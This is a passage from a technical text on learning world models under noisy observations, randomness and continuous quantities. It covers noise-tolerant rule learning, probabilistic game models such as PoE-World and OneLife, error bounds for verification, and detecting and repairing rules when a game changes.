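Most of the guarantees so far assume that observations contain no errors, that nothing happens by chance, and that states consist of whole numbers or true-or-false facts. These assumptions usually fit software and microchips, but a robot's cameras can misread, its wheels can slip, and its arm can stop at any fraction of a millimetre.

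Suppose a record shows the player pressing "right" with open floor ahead and staying put, which the wall rule forbids. The player may have moved and the recorder noted the wrong position, or the floor may be slippery and the player really did stay. If 5% of such moves go wrong in this way, a learner that sees only separate transitions gets the same data in both cases. A learner that sees longer runs can tell them apart, because the next state shows the player one cell further on after a recording error but not after a slip.

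A deterministic rule is the correct model of the world with the bad recorder, but the slippery world needs a model with probabilities. Continuous quantities cause a different problem, because infinitely many rules differ from the true one by less than any instrument can measure.

### One wrong observation

Suppose a learner's rules for "right" depend only on whether there is a wall in the next cell, which gives four possible rules. A correct record of a player moving onto open floor leaves two of them, the wall rule (move unless there is a wall) and "always move". If the recorder then wrongly records a move when a wall stopped the player, that record removes the wall rule and leaves "always move" as the only model in the version space.

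With clean data, the learner had finished once only one model remained. Here, the one remaining model has the wrong rule. A later, correct record of a blocked move would eliminate that model and leave the version space empty, but it would not bring back the true rule.

The true rule remains a candidate only if every record is right. With an error rate of 1%, the chance that all the records are right is 37% for 100 records and 0.004% for 1,000.

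Planners that come with a proof that their plans never fail are just as vulnerable to noisy observations. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) describes the elimination algorithm, a standard way to learn a list of conditions joined by "and". It starts with every possible condition and deletes any that was false in a positive example. Stern and Juba's safe planner finds preconditions in the same way. If one record wrongly shows "unlock" working without a key, the planner permanently deletes the key condition. It may then return plans that fail, even though the proof contains no mistake.

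### Choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements

In 1988, Dana Angluin and Philip Laird analysed a learner that returns the model disagreeing with the fewest records. They assumed that each recorded outcome has two possible values and is wrong with the same probability η, independently of the other records and of the case itself. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) calls minimising disagreements the natural counterpart of searching for a model that fits every record, which in general no longer exists when records can be wrong.

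To see why it works, take a model that is wrong on a fraction p of cases. Where the model is right, it disagrees with the record if the record is wrong. Where the model is wrong, it disagrees if the record is right. Its expected rate of disagreement is therefore

```
(1 − p) · η  +  p · (1 − η)   =   η + p · (1 − 2η)
```

If η is below one half, this rate rises with p, so the true rule has the lowest expected rate. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, describes this as preserving the expected order of the hypotheses. At η = 1/2 every model disagrees with half the records, and the data contain no information about the rule.

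The learner sees only a sample, so a bad model may look better than the true one by luck. A model with an error rate above ε has an expected disagreement rate at least ε(1 − 2η) higher than the true rule's. If every model's measured rate is within half that distance of its expected rate, no such model can win. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value, shows that for N models this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of records is

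```
m ≥ 2 / (ε² · (1 − 2η)²) · ln(2N/δ)
```

This is Angluin and Laird's bound. In place of η, the learner can use any upper limit on η that is below one half. Diochnos explains that the learner can estimate such a limit from a separate set of examples.

The earlier example, with 20 kinds of situation, about a million models, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, required about 18,500 clean observations. At an error rate of 10%, Angluin and Laird's formula gives about 60 million. Most of the increase comes from the method of proof, which controls every model's disagreement rate separately.

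Comparing each wrong model with the true rule shows that far fewer records are enough. A wrong model can fit the records at least as well as the true rule only if at least half of the records on which the two differ are wrong. For a model with an error rate of at least ε, the chance of this after m records is at most e^(−cεm). Here c = 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)), where η is the probability that a record is wrong, so c is 0.4 when 10% of records are wrong. Summing this bound over a million models gives a requirement of about 46,200 records.

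We can again do better by considering each kind of situation directly. The right model is selected if most of the records are correct for each of the 20 kinds. If each kind has a probability of at least 0.001, the numbers of records needed for 99% confidence are as follows.

| Share of wrong records | Records that are enough |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7,600 |
| 10% | 19,000 |
| 40% | 376,000 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

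So a learner can still find exactly the right rule from noisy data, and that rule holds for worlds of every size if the larger worlds add no new kinds of situation. But a single record is no longer enough to refute a model, and every conclusion has some probability of being wrong, however small.

Noise can also make the computation harder. The elimination algorithm is fast on clean data, but for some classes of models, finding the one that disagrees least often with the data is computationally difficult. Diochnos gives the example of lists of facts that must all be true.

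### Errors that follow a pattern

The assumption of independent errors is the weak point in practice. For example, a camera above 9 by 9 worlds might be unable to see column 7 and report any player who steps into it from column 6 as still in column 6. It would give a wrong outcome for "right" in about 7% of valid states, far below one half. Yet the column-six rule would agree with every record, while the true wall rule would disagree with about 7% of them. If the learner can express the column-six rule, choosing the rule with the fewest disagreements gives the wrong answer however many records there are.

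Experiments on automata, which are machines with a finite number of internal states, support the same conclusion. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L* Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) tests L*, an algorithm that learns such a machine by querying it, on machines whose answers are corrupted in several ways. The tests examined whether the learned machine was closer to the original than the corrupted one was. L* did well when a random process produced the errors and poorly when the errors were structured.

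An adversary who can insert false records needs very few of them to stop a learner from finding out what happens in rare cases. Suppose two rules differ on a fraction ε of cases, and the adversary controls a fraction β of the data. By inserting only those cases, with the wrong outcome, the adversary can make wrong outcomes as common there as right ones. This requires β = (1 − β)ε, or β = ε/(1 + ε). The data then look the same whichever rule is true, so no learner can tell the two apart. If the rules differ in one case in a thousand, it is enough for about 0.1% of the data to be false. Diochnos calls this style of argument the method of induced distributions.

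### Letting a logic program make mistakes

Inductive logic programming systems must also either fit every record or tolerate some errors. The 2020 version of Popper has to fit every example, so each wrong record forces it to add something to the program. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) says this typically produces an overly large program with extra clauses that cover only noisy examples. The paper instead uses the minimum description length principle, which prefers the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with its help.

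In a simple version, a program gets one penalty point for each literal and one for each example it gets wrong. Suppose walls blocked 30 of 100 attempts to move right, and the recorder wrongly marked three other attempts, each from a different cell, as blocked.

| Program for "blocked" | Literals | Wrong examples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never blocked | 0 | 33 | 33 |
| Blocked by a wall | 4 | 3 | 7 |
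| Blocked by a wall, or in any of those three cells | 13 | 0 or more | 13 or more |

The wall rule wins even though it contradicts three records. More data at the same error rate will not help the longest program. If the player moves from one of those cells 100 times and the recorder makes one mistake, a clause for that cell matches the one mistaken record and gets the other 99 wrong.

An exhaustive search can still prove that no program in the hypothesis space has a lower total. But the learner is no longer guaranteed to account for everything in the record, and it may treat a rare rule as noise. In the world with keys, a player who holds a key cannot step onto another unused key. That exception takes seven literals when written as a clause in the style of the wall rule. The program with the lowest total leaves the exception out unless it corrects at least eight examples, even if all the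 records are accurate.

*Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) replaces the simple count with the exact length of a message that encodes the program and then the data given the program. The programs can include probabilities. This method performed about as well as an earlier description-length method on noisy data and needed fewer examples. It also penalizes programs that cover too much, so it can learn from positive examples alone. In Gold's example of a gate that works for up to n lamps, this penalty is a reason to prefer a limit over "no limit" when every record is a success, but it can't rule out a gate that works with any number of lamps.

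SIFT, which invents predicates from sequences of actions, has a similar weakness. If the recorder misses the "drop" between two "pick" actions in the delivery world, the predicate "the agent is holding the package" appears to become true twice in a row, and SIFT rejects it even though it is correct. Gösgens and colleagues suggest rejecting a predicate only after it has conflicted with k traces, but leave this for later work.

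Suppose each of 100 traces independently has a 1% chance of conflicting with a given correct predicate because of a recording error. With k = 1, as now, SIFT would reject the predicate 63% of the time, compared with 0.3% for k = 5. The guarantee that correct predicates always pass would be replaced by a high probability that they do. A wrong predicate would also survive until five traces had conflicted with it. Some conflicts appear only when SIFT combines information from several traces, and the suggestion doesn't specify how to count those.

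### A world that is itself random

When the world involves chance, the model must return a probability for each possible next state, and exact correctness means that every probability equals the true one. Stella and Loguinov built a test world called fish for this case. Each fish chooses one of four directions with equal probability and moves one cell that way, or stays put if a wall is there.

QORA and TreeThink need no special mechanism for a random world, because they already count how often each change followed each test result. They stop adding tests when none improves the score S (the average probability assigned to what occurred), even if observations in the same group still show different changes. A leaf of a TreeThink tree then returns the distribution of the changes recorded there.

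The score is a much weaker signal here than in the wall world, as we can work out from the true probabilities.

| Walls next to the fish | Chance of staying | Chance of each open direction | S for the exact rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.375 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0.625 |

Guessing evenly among the five possible changes gives S = 0.2. Stella and Loguinov report about 0.3 for QORA's best rule, which tests for walls around the fish. In the wall world, a score of 1 shows that the learner has explained all its data, but the fish world has no equivalent score to show that learning is finished.

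QORA treats all apparent randomness as missing information, and no score can show when the remaining randomness is real. A learner that tries one test at a time would make the opposite mistake on the gate with the lever and the lamp, recording its deterministic behavior as a 50% chance.

Randomness also makes it harder to keep out irrelevant tests. In the fish world, QORA's use of computing resources sometimes rose suddenly until the program crashed, and Stella and Loguinov had to lower α from 0.01 to 0.001 to prevent this. TreeThink converged reliably at 0.01. One likely reason is that QORA skips only the observations its best rule already predicts, and in a random world there will always be some that the rule doesn't predict.

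### Exact structure and estimated probabilities

Learning the fish world means discovering that only the four neighbouring cells matter and finding the probabilities. The first task is a choice among finitely many sets of tests. If the right set scores higher than every other set by some fixed amount, then with enough data the learner will choose exactly that set with a probability as close to 1 as we like.

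A probability can take any value between 0 and 1, and counting outcomes only gives an estimate of it. If a fish in open water moves left with probability 0.25, the chance that exactly 2,500 of 10,000 moves are to the left is about 0.9%, so a model learned from these counts will nearly always contain a slightly different number, such as 0.247 or 0.254.

Stella and Loguinov's transfer test shows the effect. They trained QORA on 150,000 observations of a single fish in 8 by 8 worlds, then applied it, without further learning, to larger worlds with up to 16 fish. The size of the world made no noticeable difference to the error, but the error grew in proportion to the number of fish. We should expect this from a rule with the right structure, because the error is summed over objects. If the model treats each fish separately and is slightly off for one, its total error is 16 times as large for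 16 fish in similar surroundings.

We can therefore still bound the error for every world size, though this is weaker than proving equality. Suppose the learned rule tests only the four neighbouring cells. There are 2⁴ = 16 patterns of walls and five possible changes, so there are 80 probabilities to estimate. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 48,400 observations of each pattern are enough for all 80 estimates to be within 0.01 of the truth, with 99% confidence. The same 16 patterns occur in every larger world, so the error bound of 0.01 for each fish holds there too.

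Extra knowledge can make exact answers possible again. If we know that every probability in the fish world is a multiple of one quarter, the learner can round its estimates to the nearest quarter. Each estimate then only has to be within 1/8 of the true value, and 310 observations of each pattern give all 80 exact values with 99% confidence. A program with the instruction "choose one of four directions at random" relies on this kind of knowledge, because counts alone could not justify preferring it to a program with slightly unequal chances.

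Small errors in the probabilities also add up over time. If the model misplaces at most a share ε of the probability at each step, it misplaces at most tε after t steps. With ε = 0.001, the predicted probability of an event 100 steps ahead could be off by as much as 10 percentage points.

Noisy, random or continuous observations most weaken claims that something can never happen. TreeThink's leaves give probability zero to any change they have not recorded, but an event that did not occur in n observations may still have a probability of about 3/n. Unless we assume a list of possible outcomes, the data support only the claim that the event is rare.

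### PoE-World and OneLife

Two recent systems apply the idea of learned random rules to much richer games. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model write hundreds of small Python programs, each of which covers one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". The system turns each program into a probability distribution and multiplies the distributions together, with a weight θ for each program:

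```
p(next state)  ∝  p₁(next state)^θ₁ · p₂(next state)^θ₂ · p₃(next state)^θ₃ · …
```

Suppose one program gives the player an 80% chance of moving and a 20% chance of staying, and all the others give the two outcomes equal probability. If the first program has a weight of 1, the predicted chance of moving is 80%. A weight of 2 raises it to 94%, and a weight of 0 lowers it to 50%. The system picks the weights that make the recorded play most probable and deletes programs whose weights are very low.

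PoE-World adds a little noise to every program so that no value has probability zero. One surprising observation therefore changes the programs' weights but doesn't refute any of them. This makes the learner robust, but it also means there is no version space to narrow down. Piriyakulkij and colleagues say that the model tends to allow too many possible futures, and they add hard constraints to exclude physically impossible scenes.

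On 1,000 random frames of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, PoE-World's model predicted the next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder, an earlier system that writes one program for the whole world. A planner using PoE-World's model reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts. When the model had no hard constraints, the planner succeeded in 2 of 9, although the model's accuracy on the test frames was almost the same, at 30%. Nine attempts are few, but the result fits Aguilar Martín's experiments, where average accuracy was a poor predictor of a model's value for planning.

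*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presents OneLife, a system that learns from a single run through a survival game with randomly moving zombies and other creatures. Each of its laws affects the prediction only when that law's precondition holds. After an observation, the system adjusts only the weights of laws that made a prediction about it.

The main test gives the model the true next state along with several altered versions that break the game's rules, for example by letting the player craft a tool without the materials. The model should give the true state the highest probability.

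| Method of weighting the laws | True state ranked first |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 8.5% |
| PoE-World's method | 10.8% |
| No fitted weights | 13.0% |
| OneLife's method | 18.7% |

OneLife did better than PoE-World's method in 16 of 23 scenarios. But a model that matched the true dynamics exactly would score 100%, because it would give every illegal state zero probability. OneLife is therefore far from exactly correct, and Khan and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

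The model was still useful for some decisions. The researchers simulated two plans in each of three scenarios, and the model predicted a higher reward for the better plan every time. This held for fighting zombies even though the model greatly overestimated the worse plan's reward. It predicted 2.03 for making a sword first and 1.67 for attacking at once, while the true rewards were 2.0 and 1.0.

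Both systems also assume that, given the current state and action, each attribute changes independently of the others. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two lamps both light up or both stay dark. A model of this form can learn that each lamp has a 50% chance of lighting up, but it will then give a total probability of 50% to states in which only one lamp is lit, which never occur. More data can't correct this, because the true dynamics lie outside the hypothesis space. QORA and TreeThink have the same limitation because they predict each attribute with its own rule.

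### Quantities that vary continuously

Even without chance or recording errors, a continuous quantity can make exact learning impossible. Suppose a lamp lights up when the pressure on a plate exceeds some threshold between 0 and 1. Each observation shows a pressure and whether the lamp lit up. The threshold must lie between the highest pressure that left the lamp dark and the lowest that lit it, and that gap always contains infinitely many values. After 1,000 observations at random pressures, the gap is about 0.002 wide on average. A learner that chooses its own test pressures can halve the gap with each test, which narrows it to about a millionth after 20 tests but never to a single value.

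The learner can still be certain about pressures outside the gap, a thin undecided region that shrinks but never disappears. This is the continuous version of Aineto and Scala's sound and complete models.

For quantities such as position and speed, correctness usually means that M(s, a) is within ε of T(s, a), rather than equal to it, for all states in some region. This limits the error of a single step. The error over many steps depends on how strongly the model magnifies small differences between states. The model's Lipschitz constant L limits this magnification, so that two states a distance d apart lead to predictions at most L·d apart.

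Let x be the real state and y the predicted one at some moment, with a distance d between them. To find their distance one step later, we compare both next states with what the model would predict from the real state:

```
|M(y) − T(x)|  ≤  |M(y) − M(x)| + |M(x) − T(x)|  ≤  L·d + ε
```

Each step multiplies the old error by at most L and adds at most ε. Starting from no error, the limits are ε, then ε(1 + L), then ε(1 + L + L²), and after t steps

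```
error  ≤  ε · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(t−1))  =  ε · (L^t − 1) / (L − 1)      if L ≠ 1
```

If L = 1, the sum is simply tε. With a one-step error of ε = 0.01, the limits are:

| L | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 | 1,378 |

With L = 1.1 and 50 steps, the error limit is more than a thousand times the one-step error. The error can reach this limit. If the world follows T(x) = 1.1x and the model is M(x) = 1.1x + 0.01, a world that starts at 0 stays at 0, but the model predicts 11.6 after 50 steps.

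When L is above 1, improving the model only modestly delays the growth of error. If ε is reduced tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, the error limit reaches 11.6 at step 74 instead of step 50. Measuring the real state again is more effective. If an agent measures it without error every ten steps and restarts its prediction from there, the error limit stays within 0.16, even with ε at 0.01.

The argument needs a finite L, so it fails where something changes abruptly, as at the wall in Aguilar Martín's cart world.

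### Following whole sets of states

A verifier can often prove more by following a set of states through the model. It starts with all the states the system might be in, computes a set that is certain to contain every possible next state, and repeats this for as many steps as needed. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, the model can't enter that region within those steps from any of the starting states.

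For a neural network, the simplest method passes a range of values through each layer. Take a tiny network that computes

```
f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)
```

and suppose x lies between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the output must lie between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The true range is 0 to 1. The estimate is too wide because it combines the smallest value of one term with the largest value of the other, although no single x produces both.

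Splitting the input range into pieces makes the estimate tighter. With four equal pieces, the same method gives an output range from 0 to 1.5. If outputs above 1.8 are dangerous, this proves that the network never produces one for any of the infinitely many inputs between 0 and 2. The estimate from a single piece was too wide to prove this. However, the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of input variables, and over many steps the extra width in each estimate widens the next one.

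So far the proof covers only the network. To extend it to the real system, the verifier enlarges the set by ε in every direction after each step. If the real state is in the current set, the model's prediction from that state is in the next set before it is enlarged. The true next state is within ε of that prediction, so it is in the enlarged set. By induction, the real system stays inside the enlarged sets. Like a complete action model, these sets allow everything the real system can do and usually more. A proof that they avoid danger therefore also holds for the real system, provided that the model's error does not exceed ε anywhere in those sets.

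### Where the error limit comes from

That condition is hard to establish because testing reveals the error only at the states tested. Delgrange notes that current estimates of how much a learned model differs from its environment are conservative and often assume a fixed data distribution or a fully explored set of states.

One way to cover untested states is to assume that the error changes by at most K per unit of distance. If every state lies within r of a tested state with an error of at most e, the error is then at most e + Kr everywhere. The value of K is an assumption about the unknown dynamics. With K = 1 and r = e = 0.005, the bound is ε = 0.01. Covering a single quantity between 0 and 1 then requires 100 evenly spaced tests. Covering four such quantities, such as the position, speed, angle and turning speed of a pole balanced on a cart, requires 100⁴, or 100 million.

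Gaussian process regression allows a statistical version of this argument. It returns a prediction μ(x) for each state x, along with a spread σ(x) that is small near the data and larger further away. If extreme measurement errors are sufficiently rare and the true dynamics are not too irregular, there is a number β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true value is within β·σ(x) of μ(x) at every state in the region at once. A verifier can then use β·σ(x) in place of ε. The irregularity is measured by a norm that depends on the user's choice of model, and it must not exceed a known limit. If it does, the guarantee does not apply, and this may not be detectable from the data.

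Conformal prediction bounds a model's error without assuming anything about smoothness. The user fixes the model, collects new transitions and records the size of the model's error on each. If these transitions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, then the next error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking by size. With 99 recorded errors, the next error exceeds all of them with a probability of at most 1%. The user can therefore set the limit at the largest recorded error, say 0.02, and limits set this way cover the next error at least 99% of the time.

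This works for any model and any kind of noise, but the guarantee holds only on average over cases. The error could be within the limit in almost every ordinary state and exceed it every time the cart comes near an obstacle. A 99% guarantee for each step is also weak over a long plan, since a 1% chance of exceeding the limit at each of 50 steps could mean that up to half of all runs exceed it at least once. The user can instead treat each complete run of 50 steps as a single example and record its largest error. The 99% guarantee then applies to the whole of the next run, but calibration requires 99 complete runs.

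Because the result assumes exchangeability, calibrating on runs with random actions gives no guarantee for runs of a planner that seeks out high predicted rewards. The calibration runs have to use the same planner and model as the runs the guarantee is meant to cover. If the user retrains the model, they have to collect new calibration runs.

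## What happens in situations unlike any in the data?

Calibration sets a limit only for runs like the ones the user collected. The proof for the wall rule also covers grid sizes and numbers of walls that no learner has recorded. But if a new world contains crates, which block the player just as walls do, the learned rule for "right" finds no wall in the next cell and wrongly predicts a move. The output doesn't mark this prediction as a guess, because the word "otherwise" in the rule covers every case without a wall, including cases nobody anticipated.

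### More of the same, or new in kind

A larger world can contain only kinds of situations that occurred in training. Under the wall rule, this is true even of a world with 5,000 walls. If the world followed the column-six rule instead, a 9 by 9 grid would contain a kind of situation that did not occur in training.

A situation that is new in kind violates a premise of the correctness proof, and what is new about it determines which one. The examples below use a world with walls, a player, and doors that block the player unless the player and door are the same colour.

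| What is new | Example | Premise that fails |
|---|---|---|
| A class of object | A crate blocks the player | Only walls and doors can block a move |
| An interaction | All the training doors had one colour, and the player now meets a door of another | The data included every kind of situation that the possible rules treat differently |
| A hidden variable | A door opens on the third push, but the state contains no count of pushes | The next state depends only on the recorded state and the action |
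| A changed mechanic | Doors start to block players of the same colour instead | The true dynamics are the same as during training |
| A faulty reading of the scene | The vision program reports a door as open floor | The state given to the model is the real one |

Interactions missing from the data are easy to overlook because every object involved is familiar. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system that writes programs to model the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. In one game, gates react when something presses a plate. The system first recorded that a press moves a certain kind of gate permanently, but each press actually switches the gate between two positions. Both rules fitted the data from two earlier levels because play there never included a second press.

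### Premises that often go unstated

In *Continual Learning and Refinement of Causal Models through Dynamic Predicate Invention*, Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues (2026) are unusually explicit about their rule learner's assumptions: the world is deterministic, the state is fully visible, and nothing changes unless a rule predicts it. Most claims that a learned model is correct depend on four premises of this sort.

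One assumption is that the state description contains everything that matters. Suppose a door opens on the third push, but the state doesn't include the number of pushes. The same recorded state and action then lead to "stay", "stay" and "move", which no deterministic rule can reproduce. A learner that has seen the third push therefore has evidence that something is missing, and it can add a count of pushes to the state. But if the player always gave up after two pushes, the rule "this door always blocks" fits the data perfectly, and recording more pairs of pushes will never refute it.

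A proof that M equals T does not show that the learner recognises and tracks objects correctly. A program called a parser turns each picture into a list of objects. If it labels a door as floor, the model may apply a correct rule to the wrong state. During training, the same mistake can make the learner change a correct rule to explain an event that never happened. If two identical crates swap places, a program that tracks objects by matching their positions will record that neither moved. A claim that the whole system is correct would also require showing that the parser is right, at least about everything the rules use.

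Pan and colleagues' system, AWM, reports an error instead of guessing when it can't parse a screen. This exposes some failures, but a parser can also return a valid list of the wrong objects.

**The model predicts that anything its rules do not cover stays the same.** A 32 by 32 world has at least 124 walls around its border, and writing a separate rule to keep each one in place would be impractical. Rule learners therefore describe only changes. This saves a great deal of work, but it relies on an assumption about the world that can be false. Suppose a wall crumbles when the player walks into it. The rule for the player's position is still right, because the player stays put, but the model wrongly predicts that the wall will remain, even though it has no rule about walls.

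Records of the past can't establish that a world's rules will stay the same. Even a proof that the model M equals the true dynamics T in every valid state applies only to T as someone described it. If a door gets a new lock, it no longer follows that description.

### Frozen rules in altered games

Pan and colleagues tested AWM's rules in some of these situations, using unseen screens. They stopped all learning in three games and generated new play by pressing buttons at random. A set of rules accepts a transition if no rule in the set evaluates to false for it.

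| Game | Situation | Transitions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| lp85 | New play on the original levels | 2,073 | All accepted, 99.95% of next screens predicted |
| lp85 | Tiles rearranged in one level | 4,160 | All accepted, all next layouts predicted |
| ft09 | New play on the original levels | 2,026 | All accepted |
| ft09 | Hidden click pattern changed | 4,031 | All rejected |
| ls20 | New play on the original levels | 2,017 | 99.95% accepted |
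| ls20 | A switch moved by one cell | 2,074 | 99.47% accepted |

Rearranging the tiles in lp85 does not create a new kind of situation, because the rule for the game's buttons applies to any arrangement of colours. One of the two new layouts made the level impossible to win, but this did not affect the predictions, because what a button does does not depend on whether the level can be won.

The results for ls20 show that the form of a rule determines which situations count as new. Walking into a wall reduces energy in this game, but AWM had recorded such collisions on only two levels during play. Its first hypotheses predicted an energy loss only for collisions on those two levels, and they accepted only 67% to 70% of the valid new transitions. When AWM simplified its hypotheses into general rules, it predicted a loss for every collision. This was a guess that went beyond the evidence, but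 it raised acceptance above 99%.

In ft09, the researchers changed a mechanic so that a click altered 110 or 146 cells of the screen instead of 38. All 4,031 transitions broke AWM's rule that nothing else changes. Because AWM had written down this usually unstated premise, the violations signaled that the mechanic had changed.

### Noticing a violation without knowing the new rule

In the altered version of ft09, a prediction based on the old rules would have been wrong all 4,031 times, because under those rules only the cells in the old pattern change. The rejections therefore do not mean that the model could predict the altered game correctly.

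Checking a transition takes much less knowledge than predicting one. A model can reject a transition that breaks a single rule, but to predict the next state it has to get every attribute of every object right. In the grid world, the rule "the player moves at most one cell" is enough to reject a record in which the player jumps across the board, but not to predict whether the next move will succeed. Acceptance is therefore weak evidence that a transition is correct. In the ls20 tests, the rules accepted up to 0.9% of deliberately corrupted transitions.

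The check also can't prevent the first mistake, because it compares the predicted state with the one that actually followed. This is no problem in a puzzle game that the player can restart, but a robot may discover a new kind of obstacle only after hitting it.

*Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests the two abilities separately. The participants were people and five language models from 2025. Each participant first explores one of 43 small grid worlds. In one task, a rule then changes during play, and the participant has to report the first step at which the change shows. In another, the participant watches a partly hidden sequence and picks the missing part of the last frame from six options. In this second task, the models often detected that what they saw contradicted the rules they had learned, but still answered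 using those rules. Today's models are much more capable, but the distinction between the two abilities does not depend on how capable a model is.

An agent can also miss a change because it never goes where the change matters. *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (Balloch, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes WorldCloner, an agent that combines learned rules with a neural network that chooses its actions. In one test, a door began to need a different key, so the agent's usual plan failed at once. In another, deadly lava became harmless, which opened a shorter route to the goal. The old route still worked, and WorldCloner took more than 25,000 steps to react. DreamerV2, an agent with a neural world model, never found the shortcut.

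A failed prediction could mean that the world has changed or that the rule was wrong from the start. WorldCloner counts it as a change when the same rule fails twice in a row, or when predictions from the same state keep failing. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes both signs as heuristics. A better test is to repeat a recorded action from the same state. If the result differs in a deterministic world, either the rules have changed or the state description leaves something out.

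### Repairing the rules

The smallest repair keeps the rules and revises the list of objects. When a crate blocks the player, the learner can try treating crates as walls. The system in *RoleWorld* (2026) first tries to explain a wrong prediction by changing parameter values or giving the new object an existing role, and changes the rules only if that fails. If crates really do behave like walls, the proof for the wall rule covers them too. But one blocked move is weak evidence that they do, because the crate might slide when pushed from the other side.

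Crespo-Fernández and colleagues handle failures that need new rules. After every step, their system compares the predicted changes with the observed ones and responds to two kinds of error:

- If something changed that no rule predicted, the system adds every rule of a permitted form that would explain the change.
- If a rule predicted a change that did not happen, the system deletes that rule.

The permitted forms are templates that the user supplies. One of them is

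```
P(X, Y)  ←  Q(X, Y), R(Y)
```

where P, Q and R stand for predicates still to be filled in. If Q is "X moves into Y" and R is "Y is lava", then P means "X moves into lava". No such predicate existed before. The system invents it, stores it and can use it in later rules, for example in one that predicts when the player dies.

The test was a MiniHack game in which the player has to cross a 10 by 10 grid containing lava. The system first reached the goal in its second episode, while PPO, a standard method for training neural networks by trial and error, first reached it in episode 129. By step 23, the system had settled on 43 clauses, 28 of which defined invented predicates. The same model worked on a larger grid without further learning, as we should expect from lifted rules.

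Crespo-Fernández and colleagues state that the cost of generating rules does not depend on the number of objects. Their upper bound on this cost is proportional to

```
|M| · |P|ᵏ · D
```

where |M| is the number of templates, |P| the number of predicates that fit a given place, k usually 2, and D the greatest depth to which invented predicates can build on one another. With 5 templates, 20 predicates and a depth of 3, the formula gives 6,000, whether the world has 16 walls or 5,000.

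The claim is reasonable for generating rules, but it covers only part of what learning requires. Every invented predicate can increase |P|. Checking whether a rule applies can also take longer when there are more objects, although the system avoids much of this by calculating which cells are adjacent instead of searching a list. The bound also does not limit the number of observations needed. The experiments tested transfer to a larger grid but did not measure how learning time changes with the number of objects.

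The paper also proves that the system will find the right program if the templates can express it within the depth limit. The system adds every permitted rule that explains an observed change, so it adds all the true ones. It never deletes a true rule, because it deletes only rules that made a false prediction.

This establishes that the final program contains the true rules. The program may also contain false rules that no observation has refuted yet, and those can produce wrong predictions in a new situation. Both steps depend on the premises about the world. If the parser misses one move, or a lock changes, the system can delete a rule that was true when learned.

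Deleting rules can also discard useful knowledge. Suppose the system has the rule "the player moves if the next cell is floor", and the first crate stands on a floor cell. The system deletes the rule after one failed prediction, even though the rule was right in every cell without a crate. A correct replacement has to express "floor with no crate on it". If the vocabulary cannot express this, the true program lies outside the hypothesis space and the proof no longer applies.

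### Searching for what the model describes badly

These repairs begin with a failed prediction. An agent that repeats familiar actions may never encounter one, so OPINE-World searches for places where its description of the world is probably inadequate.

OPINE-World groups observations by type of object, action and context, and counts the outcomes in each group. Courtis and colleagues assume that nothing happens by chance, so mixed outcomes suggest that the description lacks a relevant fact. OPINE-World measures the mixture by its entropy, which is 0 when the outcome is certain and 1 when all outcomes are equally likely. It first adds one imaginary observation of each outcome, so that a few identical results don't count as certainty. In one of the paper's examples, the player tried to move right ten times, moved six times and stayed put four times. The added observations make this seven moves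 and five stays, which gives an entropy of 0.98.

Suppose the system tries splitting the group by whether a wall is to the right. All six moves fall in one subgroup and all four stays in the other. The average entropy drops to 0.59, and would keep falling towards 0 with more observations of the same kind. The system accepts a split only if it reduces entropy by at least 0.05 and makes the outcome nearly certain in at least one subgroup with three or more observations.

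The paper defines "ontology error" as the average entropy over all groups, weighted by the number of observations in each. An ontology here is the model's list of object types, properties and relations. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that the name is slightly misleading, because the measure also rises when the parser confuses two objects, the state has a hidden variable, or there are too few observations. A high value shows that something is wrong but not which premise has failed.

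To direct exploration, OPINE-World gives each pair of object type and action a priority, partly at random. Under the published formula, the average priority is 0.5 for a pair the agent has never tried, 0.42 for the pair with six moves and four stays, and 0.08 for a pair with ten identical outcomes. The agent therefore tends to try new objects and those with mixed outcomes before predictable ones. OPINE-World assigns no priority to an object that has not yet appeared on screen.

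Courtis and colleagues ran the system on 25 games using Claude Opus 4.8, with and without this guidance. The score compares the number of actions the system needed with a human baseline, and the maximum is 100.

| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 78.4 | 58.2 |
| Games completed | 20 | 12 |
| Levels completed | 160 of 183 | 126 of 183 |
| Different effects observed, in nine games | 920 | 449 |
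| Share of those effects that the model reproduced | 99.9% | 96.4% |

The two bottom rows, which cover the nine games in which the researchers compared exploration in detail, suggest why the guidance helped. Without it, the system could still model nearly everything it encountered, but it encountered only about half as much. In a shorter test with 400 actions per game, a version that sometimes headed for a random object scored 39.5, below both the version without guidance (53.0) and the full system (66.0). The guidance could also waste actions, as in one game where the agent investigated an uncertainty unrelated to the goal.

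The researchers also measured how much of a learned program OPINE-World had to rewrite when a game changed. They compared its usual programs with ones that had to put all the dynamics in a single function.

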